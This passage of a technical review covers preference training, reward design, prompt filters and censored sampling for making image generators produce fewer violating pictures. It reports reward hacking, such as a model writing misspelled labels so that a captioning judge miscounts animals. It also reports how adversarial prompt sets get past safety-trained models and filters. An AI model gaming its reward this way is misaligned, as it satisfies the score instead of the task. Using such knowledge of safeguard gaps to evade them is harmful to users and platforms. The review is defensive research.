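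The pairs are the only source of information, so what the model can learn about safety depends on what they contain. A pair of harmless pictures gives the model no direct information about violating ones, while a pair in which the user preferred the violating picture trains it to produce more pictures like that one.

### Scoring pictures in groups

By 2025 many leading image generators used flow matching, the form of diffusion that Qwen-Image-2.0 uses. A flow-matching model normally adds no new noise while it generates an image, so the starting noise determines the result. This is a problem for policy-gradient training, which needs steps with random outcomes.

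Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise at every step and correct the direction of movement to compensate, so that the overall mix of pictures stays the same. They then draw a group of pictures for each prompt and give each one an "advantage":

(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If two of four pictures show the right number of dogs and score 1, while the other two score 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the steps that produced the first two more likely and the steps that produced the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty. The team also made training more than four times as fast by cutting the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training, and kept all 40 for normal use.

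After training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, rose from 63 to 95 per cent. Its accuracy at writing requested text on signs rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also tested prompts unlike those in training, which bears on the prediction that preference training protects least on unfamiliar prompts. On the overall GenEval score, training multiplied the odds of success by about 11 for familiar kinds of object and by about 5 for kinds absent from training. On counting, it multiplied the odds by 19 in the standard test, but by only 6 when prompts asked for five or six objects and training had covered two to four. Training therefore still helped on unfamiliar prompts, but much less than on familiar ones. These tests measured whether images matched their prompts, and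 safety training might carry over better or worse.

Comparing pictures within a group works poorly for rare faults. If every picture in a group gets the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose a prompt produces a violating image once in 1,000 draws. A group of 20 pictures would contain one only about 2 per cent of the time, so even a perfectly accurate penalty would rarely apply. Developers who want to train against violations therefore need prompts that produce violations more often.

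Later papers mostly try to make the method more efficient. Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating a picture the same advantage, as DDPO did. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) divides the credit among the steps, and *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) groups them into chunks. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses pictures from earlier versions of the model and corrects for the mismatch with the current one. These papers concern how well training optimizes a reward, regardless of what the reward measures.

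The important question is therefore which rewards developers choose. The technical report on Qwen-Image-2.0-RL describes a recent example of preference training in a released model's development, with text-to-image rewards similar in kind to those in the experiments above. In their survey of the field, Ma and colleagues list fragile reward design as one of three bottlenecks to real-world use, along with instability when rewards are sparse and the difficulty of exploring so many possible pictures.

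### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Black and colleagues report an example of reward hacking. They rewarded an image model for drawing the requested number of animals, as judged by a second model that describes pictures in words. After training, the image model produced pictures with writing on them. One showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and the second model relied on the words rather than the number of turtles shown.

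Flow-GRPO trained the same model with and without the KL penalty, which makes it a cleaner test. In the table below, DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality. The quality and ImageReward figures come from a separate set of varied prompts.

| Reward used in training | Measure | Before | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval rules | GenEval accuracy | 63% | 95% | 95% |
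| GenEval rules | DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| GenEval rules | ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 |
| PickScore | DeQA | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| PickScore | ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

When the GenEval rules were used as the reward, the model trained without the penalty reached 95 per cent accuracy, but its pictures became clearly worse. The model trained with the penalty was just as accurate, and its pictures kept almost all of their quality.

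The PickScore results are more worrying because the table shows no damage. Every measure improved without the penalty, but Liu and colleagues report that the pictures had converged on a single style and that different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this loss of variety, which they describe and illustrate with examples but do not quantify. None of the scores in the table could have revealed it, since each is calculated for one picture at a time.

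Variety has to be measured separately. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) uses LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, averaged both over all pictures and over pictures made from the same prompt. The paper trains on the aesthetic score and uses CLIPScore and ImageReward to check for over-optimisation. Its sample pictures for DDPO and DRaFT had to come from the last version saved before the model collapsed significantly.

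Human raters have seen the decline too. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested a method called RAFT, which generates 100,000 pictures, keeps the 10,000 with the best ImageReward scores, trains on them and repeats. Raters preferred its pictures to the original model's in 49.9 per cent of comparisons after one round, 30.9 per cent after two and 21.0 per cent after three. The team attributes the decline to overfitting, but part of it may come from training a model repeatedly on its own output, which would do harm even with a perfect reward.

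Researchers disagree about the cause of reward hacking. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* attributes it to deficiencies in existing rewards, while *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) offers a proof that maximising the expected reward inevitably causes it. The two papers seem to explain different failures. As Korbak and colleagues pointed out for text models, training without a penalty for drifting from the original model would reduce variety even with a perfect reward. The mislabelled turtles, however, could appear only because the reward model could be fooled by writing in the image.

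Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Black and colleagues cited work on language models suggesting that a KL penalty may do no more than stopping training early, so they stopped by hand before the pictures deteriorated. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* found that both methods worked less well than scaling down the small set of extra weights that training had added, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. Its attempts to restore variety were less successful. Randomly disabling 95 per cent of the reward model's signals did not prevent collapse, and a bonus for variety lowered the aesthetic score.

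Flow-GRPO is the best evidence that a penalty can work better than stopping training early. Stopping the unpenalised run sooner would have preserved some quality but sacrificed accuracy, whereas the penalised run kept both, though it took longer to train. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) also argues that early stopping halts training before the collapse without addressing its cause. Even with the penalty, however, Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

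### What preference scores can show about safety

None of the gains above is evidence that a model draws fewer violating images, because an average preference score can rise while violations become more common. Suppose training doubles the share of violating images from 0.5 to 1 per cent, and the reward model deducts 2 points for each one. The extra violations would lower the average score by 0.01. In the DPOK experiment on 104 prompts, the average ImageReward score rose by 0.33, which is more than 30 times as large as that loss and would hide it.

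In theory, preference training could increase violations, reduce them or leave them unchanged. If violating and acceptable images for a prompt earn the same rewards, ideal training leaves the odds between them unchanged, and the KL penalty preserves the reference model's tendency to produce violations along with its variety. Rewarding images for matching the prompt tends to increase violations on adversarial prompts. ImageReward could have the opposite effect because its instructions told raters to rank toxic images lower, but the raters saw few such images.

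The drift towards drawings and cartoons under DDPO could lower an output filter's recall. Loss of variety can also break the assumption, in the formula for repeated attempts, that new noise gives an independent chance of a leak. If a model draws nearly the same picture every time, a given prompt will leak either almost always or almost never. A safety tester would then learn much more from trying 100 different prompts than from generating 100 pictures for one prompt.

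To find out whether preference training makes a model safer, researchers have to turn off the filters, run the same prompts, including adversarial ones, before and after the training, and count the violating images each time.

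## Experiments on preference training against harmful images

To teach an image model a content rule, a developer has to show it images that break the rule and mark them as bad. Some researchers give the model a safe and an unsafe image for the same prompt, mark the safe one as preferred, and train with DPO. Others have the model generate images and train it with a reward that falls when an image looks unsafe. Both groups compare the model before and after training with no filters running, unlike the experiments in the previous section.

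The tests mostly use the same few tools. I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") is a set of 4,703 prompts written by people, in seven categories that range from hate to illegal activity. NudeNet is a classifier that detects exposed body parts, and Q16 is one that detects inappropriate pictures more broadly. The rates below are the shares of pictures that a classifier flagged, and human reviewers might have counted more or fewer violations.

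### Pairs of pictures and penalties for nudity

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made such pairs automatically. The method was first called SafetyDPO, a name later papers still use. A language model wrote prompts about 723 harmful concepts, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful part and change as little else as possible. The image model generated a picture from each version. Training treated the safe picture as the preferred one for both prompts, so that the model would learn to leave out the harmful part when given the harmful prompt and would not lose its ability to follow instructions when given the harmless one.

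On new prompts generated by the same process, the share of inappropriate pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 51 to 7 per cent. When the team instead used a plain black picture as the preferred one, to imitate a refusal, the share fell only to 21 per cent. An image model apparently learns to draw a harmless substitute more easily than it learns to refuse.

*DETONATE*, by Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues, took both pictures in each pair from the same hateful prompt. The team generated ten pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model, with human checks, sorted them into hateful and acceptable. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO on about 100,000 such pairs lowered SDXL's toxicity score from 0.31 to 0.19, and the team's own variant lowered it to 0.12. This approach only works for prompts that sometimes produce an acceptable picture, whereas SafetyDPO's rewriting works even if every picture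 the model produces is a violation.

Labels are more reliable for some kinds of harm than for others. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also trains on pairs that differ clearly in safety. Its human annotators agreed with each other more about sexual content than about harassment.

Han, Mohamed and Li (2024), in *ShieldDiff*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by policy gradient, using a reward instead of pairs. The reward fell when NudeNet detected nudity and rose when the picture matched the prompt, as measured by CLIP. With the nudity penalty alone, the pictures lost some quality and matched their prompts less well. With both the penalty and the CLIP reward, NudeNet found no nudity in 97.8 per cent of the trained model's pictures for I2P's sexual prompts.

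### Adding a safety cost to human preference

Training only for safety seems to make harmless pictures worse. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, SafetyDPO lowered the average ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.16 to −0.11, according to Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*. Their own method, SC-DPO, trains for preference and safety together. It scores each picture by

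r(x, c) − λ · C(x)

where r is PickScore, C is a safety cost that rises with the harm a picture shows, and λ sets the price of harm. The picture with the higher combined score becomes the preferred one of its pair, and training then proceeds as in Diffusion-DPO.

In an invented example, the unsafe picture in a pair has a PickScore 1 point higher than the safe one and a cost 10 points higher. At λ = 0.05, the extra harm subtracts half a point, so the unsafe picture still wins. At 0.15, the value the team chose, it subtracts 1.5 points and the safe picture wins. DPO uses only which picture won, so once the safe picture wins, raising λ further changes nothing for that pair. Consistent with this, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered the inappropriate rate on I2P from 26.0 to 22.1 per cent, but raising it again to 0.25 lowered the rate only to 21.5 per cent and made the pictures match their prompts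 less well.

The cost comes from a separate model, which learned from 80,000 pairs of pictures that GPT-4o labelled as harmful or harmless. An extra term in its training keeps the costs of harmless pictures close together. Without it, a small difference in cost between two harmless pictures could outweigh the difference in how much people like them. Ruan and colleagues then trained the image model on 7,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 3,000 harmless pairs from Pick-a-Pic.

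SC-DPO lowered the share of inappropriate images from 31.9 to 4.4 per cent on I2P's sexual prompts, while SafetyDPO reached 10.5 per cent. On NSFW-56k, another set of sexual prompts, SC-DPO lowered the share from 57.1 to 13.7 per cent. Its average ImageReward score on Pick-a-Pic prompts rose from 0.16 to 0.28, so in this case safety training did not make harmless pictures less appealing.

Results got worse in one category, I2P's prompts about illegal activity, where the rate nearly doubled from 10.2 to 19.8 per cent. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their training data contained too few examples. But three older methods in the same comparison also raised the rate in this category, though by less, so a gap in their data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

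### SafeDiffusion-R1

SafetyDPO and SC-DPO train on pictures made in advance. As training changes the model, those pictures become less like the ones it draws, and if it starts to produce a new kind of violating image, the data contains no example of it. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model online, on new pictures it draws during training, so the feedback always concerns its current output. Like Flow-GRPO, it scores pictures in groups, here 16 per prompt. It compares each picture only with others for the same prompt, so unsafe prompts cannot dominate the training merely because their rewards vary more.

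The reward comes from HPSv2, an existing model of human preferences that needed no retraining. HPSv2 turns a text and a picture into vectors of length 1 and scores the picture by their dot product, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. For an unsafe prompt, this would give the highest reward to a violating image. Kumar and colleagues avoid that by moving the text's vector before scoring.

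They first average the vectors of five safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", and of three phrases that describe explicit content. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction v. A prompt with vector z counts as unsafe if z · v is negative. For such a prompt, the reward replaces z with

z′ = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖

where α, the strength of the steering, is 0.5. The image model still receives the original prompt, so it has to learn to answer an unsafe request with a picture that fits a safer description.

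A simplified example in two dimensions shows why this works. Let v be (1, 0) and let an unsafe prompt have the vector (−0.5, 0.87). A picture of exactly what the prompt asks for has the same vector, so without steering it scores 1, while a neutral picture at (0, 1) scores 0.87. Steering moves the prompt's vector to (0, 0.87), which becomes (0, 1) after scaling. The neutral picture now scores 1 and the unsafe one 0.87, so training favours the neutral picture.

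This reward also helps when a yes-or-no classifier would give every picture in a group the same score. The steered score varies continuously, so even if all 16 pictures for a prompt are violating, the mildest can still score higher than the rest.

The team trained and tested the method only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a base model from 2022. The main training set combined about 1,900 prompts for nudity, written by the chatbot Grok, with more than 7,100 harmless prompts about objects, numbers and positions. On I2P, the number of body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 646 to 31, and the share of pictures that Q16 classified as inappropriate fell from 48.9 to 18.1 per cent.

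The paper's abstract pairs the main model's 18.1 per cent with 15 detections instead of 31, but the 15 comes from a variant whose reward used only the unsafe phrases. Q16 classified 33.4 per cent of that variant's pictures as inappropriate. The variant's advantage on nudity is also smaller than it looks, because NudeNet's total includes feet, bellies and armpits. Without those, the count falls from 304 to 4 for the main model and to 3 for the variant. The main model is therefore about as good at preventing nudity and much better at preventing other inappropriate content.

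Safe phrases also matter for image quality. When training only penalised pictures for resembling unsafe prompts, nudity nearly vanished, but so did recognisable content. FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 91 to 167. With the steered reward, FID rose only to 99, and nudity was even rarer.

Kumar and colleagues report no results on adversarial test sets. They reworded prompts, for instance with synonyms, but measured only where the new wording fell along the safety direction. This tests the reward but doesn't test the images the trained model generates.

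### Unfamiliar prompts

In theory, preference training should protect least on prompts unlike its training data. SafeDiffusion-R1 can test this because its unsafe training prompts all concerned nudity, while I2P covers seven categories. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate pictures before and after training, and the factor by which training divided the odds. For comparison, it includes SC-DPO, whose training data covered many kinds of harm.

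| I2P category | SafeDiffusion-R1, before and after | Odds divided by | SC-DPO, before and after | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2 → 11.6 | 11.5 | 54.1 → 14.6 | 6.9 |
| Shocking | 59.5 → 14.6 | 8.6 | 41.9 → 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 → 15.9 | 4.9 | 35.1 → 15.1 | 3.0 |
| Hate | 44.2 → 16.0 | 4.2 | 21.7 → 9.5 | 2.6 |
| Violence | 46.3 → 17.3 | 4.1 | 40.0 → 17.2 | 3.2 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 → 26.0 | 1.9 | 10.2 → 19.8 | 0.5 |
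| Harassment | 37.5 → 25.1 | 1.8 | 19.7 → 12.1 | 1.8 |

Training against nudity reduced every other kind of harm too, but by a smaller factor, which fits the prediction. However, SC-DPO produced almost the same ranking of categories with much broader training data. Both methods did best on sexual and shocking content and worst on harassment and illegal activity. Much of the difference between categories may therefore be unrelated to familiarity. Nudity and blood are easy to see in a picture, while harassment often depends on who is doing what to whom.

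In SafetyDPO, Liu and colleagues trained seven versions of the model, each on one category of harm, before merging them. Averaged over the seven versions, the rate of inappropriate images fell from 51 per cent to 16 per cent in the category each version was trained on and to 19 per cent in the others. Changing the topic therefore made little difference as long as the same process had written the prompts.

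Changing the source of the prompts made more difference than changing their subject. The merged model cut the odds of an inappropriate picture by a factor of 14 on prompts from the process that produced its training prompts, but by a factor of only about 5 on I2P and 6 on Unsafe Diffusion, both of which were written by people. The three sets ranked in the same order for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. These results match the prediction, and the style of a prompt seems to matter more than its subject. This is a problem for developers who generate their training prompts with a language model, since their users will write in other ways.

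Adversarial prompts differ even more from ordinary training data. SC-DPO still produced inappropriate pictures for 5.5 per cent of the prompts in the SneakyPrompt test set and 30.2 per cent of those in MMA-Diffusion. Liu and colleagues reported rates of 7 to 12 per cent for SafetyDPO on four adversarial sets, but they built those sets from their own test prompts.

An outside test gave a much worse result. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran SafetyDPO on four adversarial prompt sets and I2P's sexual prompts. It produced unsafe pictures for 36.5 per cent of prompts on average. The two teams got nearly the same result on SneakyPrompt, 9 and 8.9 per cent, so the other four sets must have averaged about 43 per cent. Yousaf and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, Liu and colleagues used version 1.5, and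 their prompts and classifiers also differed, so neither result shows that the other is wrong. But a buyer who relied on the developers' own adversarial test would have expected far fewer failures.

### Rare failures that remain

These experiments can also test the prediction that training makes violating images rare but never impossible. Models trained with SafetyDPO, ShieldDiff, SC-DPO and SafeDiffusion-R1 all still produced some. Even SC-DPO's rate of 4.4 per cent on sexual prompts would matter if a user kept trying. If every prompt had that rate, 20 attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of producing at least one flagged image.

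Yousaf and colleagues tested Adv-Unlearn, a method that retrains the text encoder, on the 107 Ring-A-Bell prompts and found no unsafe pictures. But 107 prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, and on three other prompt sets Adv-Unlearn failed between 0.3 and 1.1 per cent of the time.

### When the reward is also the judge

All these gains depend on the classifier that measured them. If the same classifier also supplied the reward, the measurement is biased, because training removes only the violations that the classifier detects.

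ShieldDiff is the clearest case, since Han and colleagues used NudeNet both to penalise nudity in training and to count it afterwards. The resulting error could be large. In the earlier example of plain and odd violations, a classifier that labels the odd ones acceptable would flag 2.3 per cent of the trained model's pictures as violations, when the true share is 15 per cent.

Those numbers are invented, and ShieldDiff's true rate may be close to the reported one, but measuring with NudeNet cannot show whether it is. Training can also widen the gap between the two rates. Pictures that contain nudity but go undetected are not penalized, so the model can learn to produce more of them.

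The other three methods kept reward and judge further apart, though not always completely.

| Method | What guided training | What judged safety | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldDiff | NudeNet and CLIP | NudeNet | Same classifier |
| SafetyDPO | Pairs from rewritten prompts | NudeNet and Q16 | No shared classifier |
| SC-DPO | PickScore and a cost model trained on GPT-4o's labels | NudeNet and a general test for inappropriate content | I2P supplied prompts for both the cost model and the tests |
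| SafeDiffusion-R1 | HPSv2 with steering | NudeNet and Q16 | The team chose α by the nudity rate on validation prompts |

The overlap between training and evaluation seems to have distorted SC-DPO's results little. Training cut the odds of an inappropriate picture by a factor of 10 on I2P's sexual prompts and by a factor of 8 on NSFW-56k, a dataset the paper does not list among the cost model's sources. Ruan and colleagues also used PickScore both to train the model and to assess its harmless pictures, but that score fell slightly, from 20.5 to 20.4. ImageReward and HPSv2, which were not used in training, improved.

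Even independent classifiers can disagree. Yousaf and colleagues used three to judge Adv-Unlearn on the same adversarial set and got failure rates of 6.8, 2.6 and 3.2 per cent. The best check would be to have people look at a random sample of the trained model's pictures, including those that every classifier passed.

### Errors that quality scores miss

Papers on safety training usually claim that harmless pictures stay as good as before, and support the claim with FID and CLIPScore. FID doesn't use the prompt. CLIPScore measures the overall similarity between the prompt and the picture, but it is a poor measure of whether the number of objects is right. If a user asks for two green dogs and gets three, neither score is likely to change much.

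Yousaf and colleagues therefore used TIFA, a test in which a vision-language model answers specific questions about each picture, such as how many dogs it shows or what colour they are. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. The team compared eight existing safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most of these methods retrain the text encoder or erase concepts from the model, and all eight lowered the share of correct answers.

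| Model | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA, correct answers | Unsafe pictures, average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6% | 1.0% |
| Adv-Unlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1% | 0.4% |
| SLD | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| SAGE | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4% | 1.2% |

DES, which retrains the text encoder, is the best example of a loss that FID and CLIPScore don't reveal. Its FID is better than the original model's and its CLIPScore only slightly worse, yet it gets 28.4 per cent of the questions wrong, compared with 23.7 per cent for the original. On questions about food, its share of correct answers fell by 13 points, but its CLIPScore for food was about the same as for subjects where that share had barely fallen.

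Yousaf and colleagues trace the errors to the text encoder's vectors. DES moves the vectors of unsafe prompts towards safe text. It is also designed to keep the vector of each harmless prompt near its old position, but does nothing to preserve the distances between prompts. The vectors crowd together, and prompts that used to be far apart can end up close. If "three dogs" and "two dogs" are too close, the image model has trouble distinguishing them.

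The team measured the crowding by the vectors' average squared distance from their mean. DES reduced this spread to 80 per cent of its original value over all prompts, and to 68 per cent for food, the category with the largest loss. Categories with a smaller spread tended to have a larger loss (a correlation of −0.86).

SAGE, the proposed repair, adds two terms to DES's training. One is

max(0, S₀ − S)

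where S₀ is the original spread and S the current one, so it penalises crowding but leaves the vectors free to spread out. The other preserves the relative similarities between each harmless prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. Simply restoring the old neighbourhoods could bring back unsafe associations, so the team computes this term after shifting the vectors in the direction of "nudity". In a smaller test, leaving out the shift raised the average rate of unsafe pictures from 1.1 to 4.3 per cent.

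The best evidence that crowding lowers accuracy is that adding only the term against crowding raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5 per cent. No one could have confidently predicted that gain from a correlation alone. SAGE, which uses both terms, recovered most of the lost accuracy with almost no reduction in safety.

Most of these results concern methods other than preference training, but Yousaf and colleagues also ran TIFA on SafetyDPO. SafetyDPO lowered the share of correct answers on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 79.1 to 75.9 per cent. In Liu and colleagues' own tests on the same base model, FID and CLIPScore each worsened by only about 2 per cent. Preference training therefore also causes a loss that these two measures largely miss, though a smaller one than DES causes. The loss also follows a different pattern, with SafetyDPO doing worst on questions about activities and improving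 slightly on counting.

SAGE cannot repair this because it works on the text encoder, whereas SafetyDPO, ShieldDiff, SC-DPO and SafeDiffusion-R1 train the network that removes the noise. SafeDiffusion-R1 instead mixes prompts about objects, numbers and positions into its training, and its overall score on GenEval rose from 42.1 to 47.8 per cent. The rise is partly due to those prompts closely resembling GenEval's own. A version trained only on nudity prompts reached 44.1 per cent, which is better evidence that the safety training itself did no damage of this kind. Even with the added prompts, counting did not improve (31.6 per cent before, 30.0 after), and FID on everyday captions worsened from 37 to 52. Kumar and colleagues blame the worse FID on training with synthetic pictures, which differ from the photographs that FID uses for comparison. Even if they are right, the model's harmless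 pictures have changed.

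## Experiments on filters and censored sampling

Filters and censored sampling leave the model's weights unchanged, unlike safety training. What each can catch depends on whether it examines the prompt, the unfinished image or the finished image.

### Word lists and prompt classifiers

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. It is fast and predictable, but it matches spelling, not meaning, so it misses paraphrases and blocks harmless uses of a listed word.

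One common design for a prompt classifier compares the meaning of a prompt with the meanings of known unsafe phrases. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the filter flags the prompt if its vector is within a set distance of any unsafe phrase's vector. This catches many paraphrases but misses unsafe requests that resemble none of the reference phrases.

Some requests break a rule only because they combine ordinary things. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents VALOR, which has a word list, a similarity check and a check for such combinations. The combination check flags a prompt only if it is close both to a sensitive place, such as a parliament, and to an act that would be out of place there, such as pole dancing.

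The team tested VALOR on 412 prompts about behaviour in places such as temples and memorials. The full system missed 11.2 per cent of the violations. It missed 12.7 per cent without the combination check, 13.5 per cent without the word list and 16.6 per cent without the similarity check, so the similarity check seems to contribute most. The smaller differences may be due to chance. VALOR flags a prompt if any check flags it, so removing a check should never create false alarms, yet the false-alarm rate rose from 6.5 to 8.5 per cent when the team removed the combination check.

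Any prompt filter can interpret a prompt differently from the generator. A prompt that looks safe may therefore still produce a harmful image, as Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*.

### Language models as prompt filters

A language model can apply a written policy to the whole request, including combinations that nobody thought to list. How well this works depends on how well the model understands the request. Zhao and colleagues tried four small language models in VALOR. In a test of ambiguous requests, the system missed up to a third of the violations with the smallest model (1.8 billion parameters) and usually fewer than a tenth with the other three (3 to 7 billion). The language models added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

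Two other filters work from the generator's encoding of the prompt, which in theory should reduce the mismatch. Latent Guard trains a classifier on top of the text encoder. GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the encoder's vectors back into plain text, then checks that text. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SafetyDPO's test set, CoProV2, whose prompts were written by a language model, Latent Guard lowered the share of inappropriate pictures from 51 to 6 per cent. On I2P, whose prompts were written by people, the share fell only from 36 to 16 per cent. The odds of an inappropriate picture fell by a factor of about 16 on the first set and 3 on the second. SafetyDPO was also weaker on prompts written by people, so the problem is not limited to preference training.

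Both filters also blocked many harmless requests. Out of 3,000 ordinary photo captions, Latent Guard refused 13.5 per cent and GuardT2I refused 32.9 per cent. These refusals barely affect CLIPScore, because a refused caption leaves no picture to score. GuardT2I's CLIPScore was 33.2, against 33.4 with no filter. Its FID worsened from 32.3 to 38.7, because the remaining pictures come from a skewed selection of the captions.

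### Rewriting or refusing

A system can rewrite a flagged prompt instead of refusing it. A user whose harmless prompt is flagged by mistake then still gets a picture, though a slightly different one. VALOR uses a language model to write a safe version that keeps as much of the request as possible. If an output filter still flags the resulting picture, VALOR generates another, adding a request for an illustration style.

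When Zhao and colleagues removed the checks and sent every prompt to the language model, it rewrote all the violating prompts but also all the harmless ones, which defeats the purpose.

Lee, Yoon and Kang try to change each prompt as little as possible. A language model proposes several rewrites and estimates the risk of each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system picks the one with the lowest value of

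distance from the original + λ · max(0, risk − τ)

where the distance is the angle between the two prompts' sentence vectors, τ is the risk that the company tolerates and λ sets the price of exceeding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ is 0.1 and λ is 10. A close rewrite at distance 0.2 with a risk of 0.4 costs 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. A looser one at distance 0.5 with a risk of 0.05 costs only 0.5, so it wins. The original prompt is always among the candidates, at distance zero, and it wins if its own risk is below τ. The search repeats until the risk is low enough or the steps run out. The generator then draws the picture, and a vision-language model checks it. If the picture fails, the whole procedure starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

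The paper supports this selective approach with a short theorem about total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of pictures. A safeguard cannot lower the share of violating images for a prompt by more than the distance between the original and safeguarded models on that prompt. If a prompt gives violating images 60 per cent of the time, reducing that to 4 per cent requires a distance of at least 0.56. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so it does not require a safeguard to alter the pictures for harmless prompts. Training that damages those pictures therefore changes the model more than the theorem requires.

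The table shows the percentage of pictures that were inappropriate in the team's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column shows the effect on harmless captions. POSI is an earlier method that fine-tunes a language model to rewrite prompts.

| Method | Response to a risky prompt | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | Harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | None | 51 | 36 | 52 | Unaffected |
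| Latent Guard | Refuses | 6 | 16 | 10 | 13.5% refused |
| GuardT2I | Refuses | 7 | 9 | 11 | 32.9% refused |
| POSI | Rewrites | 16 | 15 | 19 | 74.1% changed |
| VALOR | Rewrites, then checks the picture | 16 | 18 | 18 | – |
| Prompt projection | Rewrites, then checks the picture | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2.3% changed |

The paper reports relative reductions of 16.7 to 60.0 per cent against "strong model-level alignment baselines", but both ends of that range come from comparisons with Latent Guard and GuardT2I, which are filters that refuse prompts. The 16.7 per cent is a fall from 6 to 5 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1. More importantly, prompt projection let through fewer inappropriate pictures than either filter and left almost all harmless captions unchanged.

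VALOR did much worse here than in its developers' tests. In those, it removed 98 to 100 per cent of the harmful content on adversarial sets, and 92.7 per cent of the pictures for I2P's sexual prompts were safe. The tests used different prompts and classifiers. VALOR's switch to illustrations could also have inflated the developers' results, if the classifiers recognise nudity less reliably in drawings than in photographs.

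Prompts from four published adversarial methods raised prompt projection's rate only from 4 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. The team leaves "online attacks", presumably ones that adapt as they go, to future work, so this test provides little evidence about how the method would perform against a user who studies the system's responses.

For such a user, rewriting has the same drawback as redrawing, because some of the pictures that replace refusals may be violations that the check missed. Prompt projection is worse in this respect, since its published algorithm returns the last picture even when every attempt fails the check. A company could easily change that final step to a refusal.

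Prompt rewriting works better when the rewriter can see the picture. Jeon and colleagues trained a vision-language model to examine the prompt and picture together, then accept the picture or revise the prompt. On I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a rewriter trained only on text left 38 per cent of pictures inappropriate. The vision-language model left 35 per cent after one revision and 31 per cent after up to three. Each revision adds computation because it requires generating another picture.

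### Censored sampling from a few minutes of labels

A safeguard that acts during generation responds to the image as it forms, regardless of the prompt. The image is hard to assess at that stage because it is still partly noise.

Yoon and colleagues showed that censored sampling can require little human work. A person looks at a grid of generated pictures and clicks on the bad ones. The team then uses these yes-or-no labels to train a small reward model r(x), which estimates the chance that picture x is acceptable. They do not train the image model any further.

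The training loss for one picture is

−w · y · log r(x) − (1 − y) · log(1 − r(x))

where y is 1 for a good picture and 0 for a bad one. The team set w between 0.02 and 0.1 in its main runs. At w = 0.1, giving a bad picture a 90 per cent chance of being good costs ten times as much as the opposite mistake. The reward model therefore learns to reject doubtful pictures, at the expense of some good ones.

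Censored sampling aims at the product p · r, where p is the model's own distribution. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so its gradient is ∇ log p + ∇ log r. A diffusion model's noise prediction already supplies the first term, and the reward model supplies the second. At each step the sampler replaces the predicted noise ε̂ with

ε̂ − ω · s · ∇ log r

where s is the current noise level and ω sets the strength of the steering. The sampler removes predicted noise from the picture, so subtracting the gradient from the prediction moves the picture towards ones that the reward model accepts. At ω = 1 the result is approximately p · r. The team used 1 for its easiest task and up to 5 for others, which targets p · r^ω and also favours acceptable pictures with higher scores over acceptable pictures with lower ones.

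A reward model that has learned only from finished pictures performs poorly on noisy ones. For three of its five tasks the team therefore estimated the finished picture first. If the noisy picture is xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, then solving for x₀ gives

x̂₀ = (xₜ − tε̂) / (1 − t)

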